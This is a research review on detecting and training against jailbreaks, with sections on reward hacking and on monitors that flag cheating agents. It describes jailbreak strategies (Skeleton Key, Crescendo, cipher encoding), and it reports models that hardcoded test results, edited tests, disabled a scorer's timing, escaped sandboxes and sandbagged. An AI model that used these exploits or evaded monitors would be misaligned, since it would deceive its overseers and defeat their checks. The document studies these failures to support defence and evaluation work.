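- They tried harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and trigger words. The near-zero scores may exaggerate the problem, though, because accuracy depends on the cutoff a probe uses to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe can rank most harmful requests above most harmless ones and still label every request harmless if its cutoff is too high.

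AUROC, which does not depend on a decision threshold, shows a milder drop in performance. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites work by Fomin (2026) in which leaving a whole dataset out of training lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points. Fomin also found that dataset-specific features did not account for the drop. Wording shortcuts are therefore a real problem, but fixing the known ones may not be enough to make probes generalise.

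*Prompted to Discriminate* adds an instruction asking the model to classify the input before the probe reads its activations. This makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels the model chooses between are meaningless. A probe's failure on an archive therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information, since the model may not represent it clearly until the prompt calls for it.

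### Removing the giveaway words

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, wanted to predict how well a probe would perform before training it. They needed datasets where probes improve gradually with more labelled examples, but many of the 26 public safety datasets they examined were too easy or too small.

On the 14 datasets where a words-only test was possible, a classifier that saw only which words each example contained scored an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of the 14, a probe reached at least 0.90 after only 32 labelled examples, leaving little room for more data to help. Other datasets ran out of labels while the probe was still improving. None of the 14 was large enough to test a probe on more than about 32,000 labels.

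Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, with up to a million labels per dataset. A minimal pair is two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. For the general-harm dataset, they took 183,660 requests from 31 public red-team sources. About 15% of the resulting pairs started from the archive that Ganguli and colleagues released. Claude rewrote each request as an ordinary person might type it, then wrote a harmless twin using as many of the same words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request was about how people get cash out of an account they do not own, and the twin was about an account they jointly own.

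Even in carefully written pairs, a word such as "never" can keep appearing in the harmful requests, and a probe can learn to detect that word. To prevent this, a program counted the words in all existing pairs every minute. When the pairs with a word only on one side outnumbered those with it only on the other by 30, the program listed the word so that Claude would use it in later pairs on the side where it was less common.

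This helped less than one might expect. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. A further round of editing cut the difference to 7,377, about 1.4% of all pairs.

The pairs are not always minimal either, since the median pair differs by seven words. A separate check flagged the label of at least one side in about 5% of pairs. The filters rejected harmful requests containing words such as "hack" or "steal", and harmless ones containing phrases such as "without getting caught", so those words can appear only in harmless requests and those phrases only in harmful ones. Wording therefore still gives some clues to the label, though much weaker ones than in most red-team data.

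For the jailbreak dataset, Wu and Wei put both halves of each pair inside the same wrapper, chosen from 257 public templates and four encodings, so a probe that only recognises jailbreaks would score no better than chance. To do better, a probe has to detect whether the request inside is harmful. They built the prompt injection dataset similarly, hiding both requests in the same email, web page or other document. The remaining three datasets cover true and false statements, sycophancy and violations of a stated policy.

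### Two laws for a probe's error

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using 32 to a million labels. They measured error as 1 minus AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. Their main results use the probe design of Cunningham and colleagues, which reads every layer at every token.

With plenty of labels, the error settles at a floor that depends on the size of the model:

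E(N) = A × N^(−a)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted floor for a model with 1 billion parameters, and a controls how quickly the floor falls as models grow. For the Qwen2.5 family and the task of telling true statements from false ones, A is 0.15 and a is 0.22. Doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion).

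The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error falls to the floor. The error is halfway to the floor when D equals B/√N, so a larger model needs fewer labels to reach that point. For this task, B is 3,400.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,646 and the fraction is 3,400/6,046, or 0.56, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56, or about 0.32. With 100,000 labels, the fraction drops to 0.013 and the predicted error to about 0.10. Another million labels would hardly help, since the error is already only about 0.005 above the floor.

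The formula somewhat underestimates how many labels this model needs. It predicts that about 8,600 labels will bring the error to 0.15, but the real probe needed about 16,000, and its error never fell to 0.10, even with a million labels. Across all seven Qwen2.5 models, the second law's predictions on this task were typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

The constants are different for other tasks. The last column below shows how many labels the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model actually needed to reach an error of 0.15.

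| Task | A | a | B | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 330 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 1,400 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 1,600 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 11,000 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 16,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 61,000 |

Recognising a harmful request inside a jailbreak took about 185 times as many labels as recognising one on its own. This suggests that a probe's good results on plain requests are a poor guide to how it will do under attack.

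The second law is least accurate for general harm and prompt injection, where the error falls more slowly than the formula predicts. Adding a constant that flattens the curve cuts the typical miss from 0.040 to 0.012 for general harm, and from 0.045 to 0.015 for prompt injection.

The laws' constants also vary between model families. On the truth task, doubling a model's size lowers the floor by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3. A developer using the laws therefore has to measure a few smaller models from the same family first. When Wu and Wei did this, they predicted the floor of the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% when they extended a straight line through the two largest measured models.

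The laws can also help developers choose a probe. Wu and Wei compared their main design with a simpler one that reads a single layer at the last token. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the truth task, the laws predicted that the simpler probe would be better with fewer than about 9,300 labels, and the actual crossover was at about 9,100. A developer with only a few thousand reviewed failures may therefore do better with the simpler probe.

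Most of these measurements come from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Wu and Wei also tested the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 with the simpler probe on the truth task, and found a similar pattern with lower errors. They leave the other tasks, including jailbreaks, for later work.

### What an archive has to contain

To show that a probe detects harm rather than wording, researchers need harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in phrasing, length and format. If the harmful prompts contain jailbreaks, the harmless ones need the same jailbreaks. Failure archives rarely include such prompts because people don't report harmless requests as failures. Researchers can write them afterwards, as Wu and Wei did, or put harmless questions inside archived jailbreaks, as Zhu and colleagues did to measure the jailbreak tax. They should also publish the score of a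 words-only classifier on the same data, because a probe that does no better gives no evidence of having found anything beyond the words.

To study why jailbreaks succeed, researchers need successful attacks, failed attempts by each method, and the plain request without the jailbreak. Gray Swan's benchmarks contain only successful attacks, so they can't support the comparison that Kirch and colleagues made. The archive from Ganguli and colleagues includes failures but usually lacks the plain request.

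Finally, each record needs to name its attack method as well as its source, so that researchers can exclude whole kinds of attack from the training data. Wu and Wei kept the two halves of each pair together when they divided their jailbreak dataset, but they did not reserve any wrappers for testing. A low error therefore doesn't show that the probe would work on a new kind of jailbreak. Training without any role-play templates and then testing on them, for example, would be harder, and closer to the test on which Kirch and colleagues' probes did badly.

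## Training defences from attacks already caught

A developer who catches a new attack usually has only a few examples of it, often from one or two people. These are too few to train a defence on, so researchers use language models to produce more. The resulting defence may still block only near copies of the original attack.

The easiest test of a defence repeats an attack from the training data with a different forbidden request. A harder test changes the details of the attack, and the hardest uses a kind of attack that is not in the training data. As with probes, researchers also need to test harmless requests disguised in the same ways.

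### Recombining tactics from real conversations

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) started from two public collections of about a million chatbot conversations each. They selected single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer. They then sent those prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. The study therefore excluded attacks that took several turns and attacks in which the tool had flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

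The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and described 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to separate the underlying request from the tactics in every prompt in the set. After grouping similar tactics, they had about 5,700, such as putting a disclaimer before the harmful content or presenting the request as a joke.

The researchers built a training set called WildJailbreak by having language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics at a time. Classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless. The researchers disguised harmless requests in the same way. The set has 262,000 examples, covering harmful and harmless requests in both plain and disguised form. The harmful requests come with refusals and the harmless ones with ordinary answers.

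Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed all refusals, plus 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They also tried leaving out parts of WildJailbreak. The table's first three columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of harmless requests the model refused. "Do Anything Now" is a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks.

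| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Do Anything Now attacks | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain requests only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |

The model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, because it had largely learned to refuse the disguise. Adding harmless examples fixed this and, more surprisingly, also helped against the Do Anything Now attacks. One plausible reason is that when harmful and harmless requests share the same disguises, the model has to learn to recognise the underlying request, which also helps with disguises that weren't in its training data.

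Training on the full set protected the model better against attacks built like the training examples (1.7% succeeded) than against the separate collection (14.0%), so the protection generalised, but incompletely. Even the separate collection may not have been very new to the model, since the users whose tactics it was trained on probably knew some of the same jailbreaks.

Another model in the study improved mainly against near copies of attacks in its training data, which came from older public safety datasets, including the Do Anything Now collection. The success rate of attacks from that collection fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the rate for WildJailbreak attacks fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the answers in the older datasets also contributed to the weak result, because the datasets' makers meant them to be ranked against each other, not imitated by a model.

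Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model noticeably safer, but it needed up to 60,000 to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time.

### Responding to a handful of examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind they find, instead of relying on a defence that can withstand everything. The researchers tested this on three models that newer ones have since overtaken (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), with the classifier Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts. They used six attack strategies, each with a form the defender could observe and a variant it could not.

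| Strategy | Observed form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request until it works | Also garbles or translates words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add warnings instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
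| Crescendo | Approaches the topic gradually over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The defender saw a few successful attacks from each strategy, in some tests only one. A language model summarised how an example worked and wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation and made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some attempts were poor copies, such as one that kept the form of the attack but asked for something harmless.

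They compared five ways of using the examples and their variants:

- training Llama Guard on them, together with an equal number of harmless prompts
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing Llama Guard the five most similar known attacks whenever it judged a new prompt
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and blocking any prompt that fits one
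- having a language model write a reminder about safe behaviour to add to the user's prompt.

Training Llama Guard worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the observed forms and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants, averaged over the three models. The text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the observed forms but did much worse on the variants, as expected of a method that depends on wording.

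Much of the benefit came from proliferation. When the researchers filled the training set by repeating the single examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded against the trained classifier, averaged over observed forms and variants. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped this defence too, though not consistently.

A 15-fold cut in an attack's success rate may not stop a persistent attacker. Suppose an attack used to work half the time and now works one time in 30. Someone who tries 20 independent versions still has about an even chance of getting one through. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm one success can do, and Peng and colleagues say rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage. Rapid response also helps more if the attacker has to keep using the jailbreak for a long time,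 because the developer has longer to notice and block it.

The trained classifier hardly increased refusals of ordinary prompts, but the researchers had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. They had also taken the ordinary prompts from a collection of conversations filtered to remove inappropriate content. Few of these prompts are likely to have looked like jailbreaks, so the test could easily have missed a classifier that blocks disguised prompts even when they are harmless. Plain harmless requests failed to reveal this problem in the WildTeaming study. The model whose safety data contained only harmful examples refused 10.0% of them, close to the 8.4% for the model with no safety data, and the problem appeared only when the harmless requests were disguised.

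### Attacks that nobody notices

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, but not while the model is writing it. A careful check may have to wait because it is slow or expensive, or needs a person. But the whole method depends on the check eventually succeeding, which is a strong assumption.

In the experiment, a classifier built on Llama 3 70B decided which answers were harmful, and the researchers treated its decisions as the truth. If it missed a harmful answer, the attack would not count as a successful example to learn from or as a failure of the defence in the tests. The measured improvement therefore applies only to attacks that the classifier could recognise.

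A real detector doesn't have to catch every attack, because one example may be enough. If it catches one success in 100, the developer will probably get an example eventually, although on average 99 successes will go unnoticed first. If it can't recognise a certain kind of attack at all, the developer gets no examples to proliferate. This could happen with encoded answers if the detector can't decode them.

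The experiment also omits the hardest test, which is an attack strategy the defender has never seen. Every unseen variant belonged to a strategy the defender had already observed, so the 15-fold cut is evidence only about attackers who modify a known method. Measuring performance on new methods would have required training on five strategies and testing on the sixth. Kirch and colleagues ran a similar test, and their probes often failed on attack methods missing from the training data.

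Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system adapts might design attacks around it. They also suggest that monitoring will help most if the majority of people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. A developer could then learn about an attack from a bug bounty before anyone uses it to do damage.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that rapid response is now used in production systems, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the company's stricter protections for models that might help someone build a weapon. It also found that hostile submissions can corrupt a rapid response pipeline.

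### Learning from the model's own refusals

A caught jailbreak shows what the model shouldn't have answered, but training also requires a better response. If the model refuses the same request when a user asks plainly, that refusal can be used. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond to a jailbroken request as they already respond to the plain one.

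The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each in several kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play, text added before or after the request, and a long list of harmless requests that hid the harmful one. They ran the plain and wrapped versions through each model and kept only the cases where it refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 cases, depending on the model. They then trained each model to respond to the wrapped request with the refusal it had given to the plain one.

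On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The reported rates combine kinds of jailbreak that appeared in training with kinds that didn't, so they don't show how much of the improvement carried over to new kinds.

The model also became more reluctant to help. It answered 73.1% of disguised harmless requests from WildJailbreak, down from 98.1%. Irpan and colleagues had left out harmless examples to compare training methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce the problem. The WildTeaming results support this.

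A second version of the method trains the model so that its activations on the end of the wrapped prompt match those on the plain prompt, without training on any response. This version stopped fewer attacks than the first but also refused fewer harmless requests. On Gemini, 52.2% of attacks in the first test set still succeeded, and the model answered 95.2% of the disguised harmless requests.

Consistency training can use a failure record only if the plain request is available and the model refuses it. The plain request is often missing, although GPT-4 could probably recover it, as it did for WildTeaming. If the model complies with the plain request, the training would teach it to be consistently unsafe.

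### Whether old data go stale

Failure archives often include the refusals that developers wrote or generated when they fixed a problem. Irpan and colleagues give two reasons why reusing these refusals to train the next model might do harm. The developer's policy may have changed since, so an old refusal would teach the old policy. The old responses may also come from a weaker model, and imitating them could make the new one worse.

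To test the second possibility, they trained some models on responses from the previous generation, using Gemma 2's responses for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures below are percentages, each averaged over two test sets and rounded.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 70 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 4B, older model's responses | 11 | 83 |
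| Gemma 3 4B, its own responses | 27 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before training | 66 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 27B, older model's responses | 12 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B, its own responses | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before training | 58 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, older model's responses | 13 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, its own responses | 6 | 76 |

On both Gemma models, training on the older responses blocked more attacks but caused more refusals of harmless requests. On Gemini, it blocked fewer attacks and caused fewer of these refusals. The older responses were therefore not consistently worse, and the two kinds of data mostly seem to have led to different compromises between safety and helpfulness. The figures for harmless requests are rough because the two test sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts.

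On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models trained on older responses scored lower than models trained on their own responses. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for both Gemma models and 0.5 for Gemini. The margin of error on each score is about one point, so the Gemini difference could easily be chance.

Training on much older responses did more damage. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When trained on its own answers, it scored 89.1%. The GPT-3.5 data did not harm Gemma 2 27B, a weaker model. The harm may therefore depend on how much more capable the new model is than the old one, although GPT-3.5 also came from a different company and may differ in style as well as ability.

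These experiments test whether saved responses go stale. Saved attacks can also lose their value when newer models already resist them. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by running each attack on the current model and keeping only those that still worked, but even a large archive might yield few usable cases if the model is robust.

### Letting agents look for the fix

Choosing training data and methods takes researchers a lot of time, and some now give the job to AI agents. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that an agent reduced failures such as sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak by fine-tuning models with little human help.

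Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. They chose widely studied problems that a deployed model might plausibly have, rather than failures from a developer's incident records. For each problem, they found a small open-weight model that showed it on public benchmarks, so the failures were real behaviour in those models. Some of the test material came from people attacking models, such as prompt injections written by players of the online game Tensor Trust.

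For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and read one another's results. They could not see the benchmarks' test examples or train on answers from a stronger model. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark for that failure.

On jailbreaks, the best method closed 67% of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect score. More importantly, for all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For jailbreaks, this benchmark used a family of attacks the agents hadn't worked on, so the fix passed a version of the test that *Rapid Response* didn't include. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, which is further evidence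 that variety in the attacks matters.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues checked that the trained models kept their general knowledge and their ability to do maths and follow instructions. They did not check for refusals of harmless requests, so the jailbreak fix may have increased these, as consistency training did. In later experiments on larger models, they did reject methods that increased such refusals.

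A monitor confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of these, the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, which amounts to deliberately producing near copies. None of the ten ranked among the top three for its failure.

Agents can work this way only when a benchmark already exists. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool to turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. For now, someone usually has to build the test for a newly caught failure before an agent can start looking for a fix.

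## From reports of reward hacking to labelled datasets

In February 2025 Anthropic described reward hacking in a few paragraphs about one model, and by April 2026 researchers had published thousands of labelled examples. Most come from models that researchers had told to cheat, and these support different conclusions from the examples in which models cheated without being asked.

### Code written only to pass the tests

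Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a document published with the model to describe its testing and risks, reported a habit the company called special-casing. Programmers often give a coding agent tests, small programs that check whether its code produces the right results for particular inputs. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't find a general solution, it sometimes wrote code that simply returned the results the tests expected. It also sometimes changed the tests to match what its code produced.

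The model tended to cheat after several honest solutions had failed, particularly when the tests contradicted each other or an unusual input didn't fit the general approach. It often left a comment in the code marking the special case, so these instances were fairly easy to find.

Anthropic's user testing missed the habit, which is rare in normal use. Anthropic found it by running classifiers on transcripts from the model's training, and concluded that the model had learned it through reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It also ran similar classifiers on the model's reasoning for 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking. A researcher who had only those records would have had no reason to study the problem.

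Anthropic partly fixed the behavior before release by changing the training, and said this made it much less frequent in typical use. It suggested that developers who still encountered the behavior use a system prompt asking for general solutions, and monitor for repeated cycles of editing and testing one file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files. But Anthropic didn't publish how often the behavior occurred before or after the fix, so outsiders couldn't tell how well the fix had worked.

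### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic later measured reward hacking with coding problems that have no honest solution. This makes cheating much easier to detect, because the tests can only be passed by cheating. The company used the same idea for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The table shows how often two models cheated, in per cent, according to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results.

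| Impossible task | Model | Without a warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3 | 3.8 |

Mythos Preview had the lowest reward hacking rates of any Claude model up to then on the coding problems. But all four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If the test was that small, the two models differed by only three attempts without the warning.

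The warning nearly halved Mythos Preview's cheating rate on the coding problems, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks with the warning than without it. A developer who adds such a warning to the system prompt therefore needs to retest it on each model.

The latest figures come from a different test, which Anthropic reported when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

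These rates don't continue the series in the table, because escaping from a sandbox and faking a test result are different ways to cheat. Training might stop one without stopping the other.

### What a falling rate shows

With more than 1,800 scenarios, a drop from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, so the newer models escape less often on this test. It is harder to tell whether they also cheat less in ordinary work. The rates do not show how often models cheat there, because most of what users ask for can be done honestly.

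Another difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

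Anthropic used interpretability tools to measure how often a model treated an audit as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

These figures are some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain most of the fall. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were about equally likely to act on the belief that they were in a test, but Mythos 5.1 escaped from the sandbox over six times as often. The comparison is rough because the audits and the sandbox scenarios were different tests, and one may be easier to recognise as a test.

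Rates can also change when the detector changes but the model does not. In March 2026 Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector on Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. The new detector flagged nine cases that the original had missed. Anthropic marked those answers wrong and lowered the model's best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

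A more worrying possibility is that training has taught a model to cheat in ways the detector can't see. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, warned in June 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating discourages obvious cheating but also rewards cheating the monitor misses. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* argues that evaluators would need to look more carefully if blatant reward hacking disappeared. It suggests that developers might do better to fix the scorer when they catch a model exploiting it.

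This concern applies less to impossible coding tasks, where passing is itself proof of cheating, than to rates that rely on a monitor's judgement.

### How METR found its cases

METR had been running models on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Most of its examples of reward hacking came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It wrote code that found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scorer needed for accurate timing, so the program appeared correct and almost instantaneous.

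An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, at roughly 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that RE-Bench made cheating easier by showing the model the whole scoring program, which may also have given it the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different. The rate of reward hacking reported for o3 could therefore be 0.7%, roughly 30% or 100%, depending on which tasks are counted.

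o3 often seemed to know it was cheating. After it planned the graphics-processor exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with important research, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

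METR also paid people to attempt its tasks and rewarded them for high scores. It knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

METR's staff looked for reward hacking on RE-Bench by inspecting runs with unusually high scores. They then read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. This reading found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced a high score.

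This search didn't work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1 and honest solutions often reach it. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the HCAST transcripts and report suspected cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff reviewed what they flagged.

The methods also missed different cases. When METR compared them on RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score search found three real cases and the monitor found four, but they had only two in common. METR concluded that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking.

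Even a careful reader can't always decide what counts as reward hacking. In one task, agents often assumed that the answers to some contest problems were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have taught the model to look for answers, but it acknowledged that this wasn't clearly cheating.

METR normally couldn't see o3's reasoning, so it gave OpenAI a classifier to run on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI returned the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking. This is good evidence that the classifier was right about the cases it scored highest, but 10 random cases are too few to show how many it missed.

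### MALT

METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) because it was using language models as monitors without a reliable way to check them. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 tasks. METR published 7,179 of the transcripts and withheld those on tasks that were not already public, partly to keep the tasks out of future training data.

| Kind of transcript | Number | Did people review them? |
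|---|---|---|
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 | Yes |
| Runs prompted to show a behaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | Yes |
| Runs presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

METR counts 103 natural examples of reward hacking across 98 runs, because it counts labels and a run can have more than one. In 73 of the runs, the model bypassed a task constraint, for example by submitting a copy of the original model when it was supposed to train a new one faster. In the other 25, it only ignored an instruction, such as a rule against training on handwritten answers. The model was o3 in 44 of the 98 runs.

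The other natural labels cover giving up early (32), reasoning about elements of the task (15), and miscellaneous behaviour such as hardcoding an answer or noticing the test (34).

METR found the reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and using models to help classify transcripts. People checked every case before including it. The score search is more likely to find cheats that worked, and the word search is more likely to find models that describe what they are doing, so both could miss a model that cheated without saying so and got an ordinary score.

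The 1,505 prompted runs all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and show sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. METR told the model to sabotage its work, imitate a weaker model or refuse on a pretext, among other things. None of these runs was meant to show reward hacking. METR also tried prompting models to reward hack, but this "did not work very well".

The prompted model often mentioned its instructions, which would have made the monitors' job too easy. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 remove these mentions, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR applied the same procedure to all the reasoning in the dataset and found no wrong edits when it checked 100 runs. The edited transcripts therefore seem to show a model that wanted to fail, when it was following an instruction.

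### How well the monitors did

Each monitor read a transcript in pieces and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best one, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR set the threshold so that monitors flagged 5% of benign runs, about as many as its staff could review during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

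If 10,000 runs contained reward hacking at the 0.7% rate seen with o3 on HCAST, the monitor would catch about 61 of the 70 cases and wrongly flag nearly 500 other runs. Only about one in nine flagged runs would contain reward hacking.

METR made the reasoning harder to follow by shortening it, making it vague, mixing languages or adding irrelevant remarks, but the results barely changed. Hiding the reasoning altogether made sandbagging harder to detect but had little effect on the detection of reward hacking. METR suspects this is because an attempt to hack usually appears in the code, while sandbagging may leave no sign outside the reasoning.

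The monitors made some glaring mistakes. In one run, the agent altered the clock that the scorer used to time its program. A monitor using o4-mini gave the run a rating of 0 and described the agent's work as valid optimisation.

The benign runs also limit what the AUROC can show. In METR's list of transcripts, 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which produced only 27 of the 98 reward-hacking runs. Only one reviewed benign run came from o3. The AUROC therefore mostly measures how well the monitors distinguished other models' reward hacking from Claude's benign runs.

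METR didn't train its monitors on these labels, so the monitors couldn't have learned this pattern from them. But a probe or classifier trained on MALT could score well by learning to recognise Claude. A fairer test would compare honest and dishonest runs by the same model on the same task.

METR also excluded runs with other labels from its main results. When it included them, the monitors often misclassified other misbehaviour as reward hacking, and their scores fell.

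### Why MALT doesn't give a base rate

METR warns against estimating how often models cheat by dividing MALT's cases of reward hacking by the number of transcripts, which gives about 1%. One reason is that some transcripts are mislabelled, as METR's own estimate of labelling errors shows.

METR estimates from its reviewed runs that about 6% of the presumed benign labels are wrong. That would be about 494 of the 8,229 runs, or five times the number of confirmed reward-hacking runs. Some of the 494 may instead show a model giving up early or hardcoding an answer. If they had the same mix of behaviours as the confirmed natural cases, about 280 would be reward hacking. But METR searched mainly for reward hacking, so the mix among the missed cases may be quite different.

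MALT has 9,414 transcripts, excluding the prompted runs. The rate of reward hacking in these transcripts would be about 1% if none of the errors were reward hacking and about 6% if all of them were.

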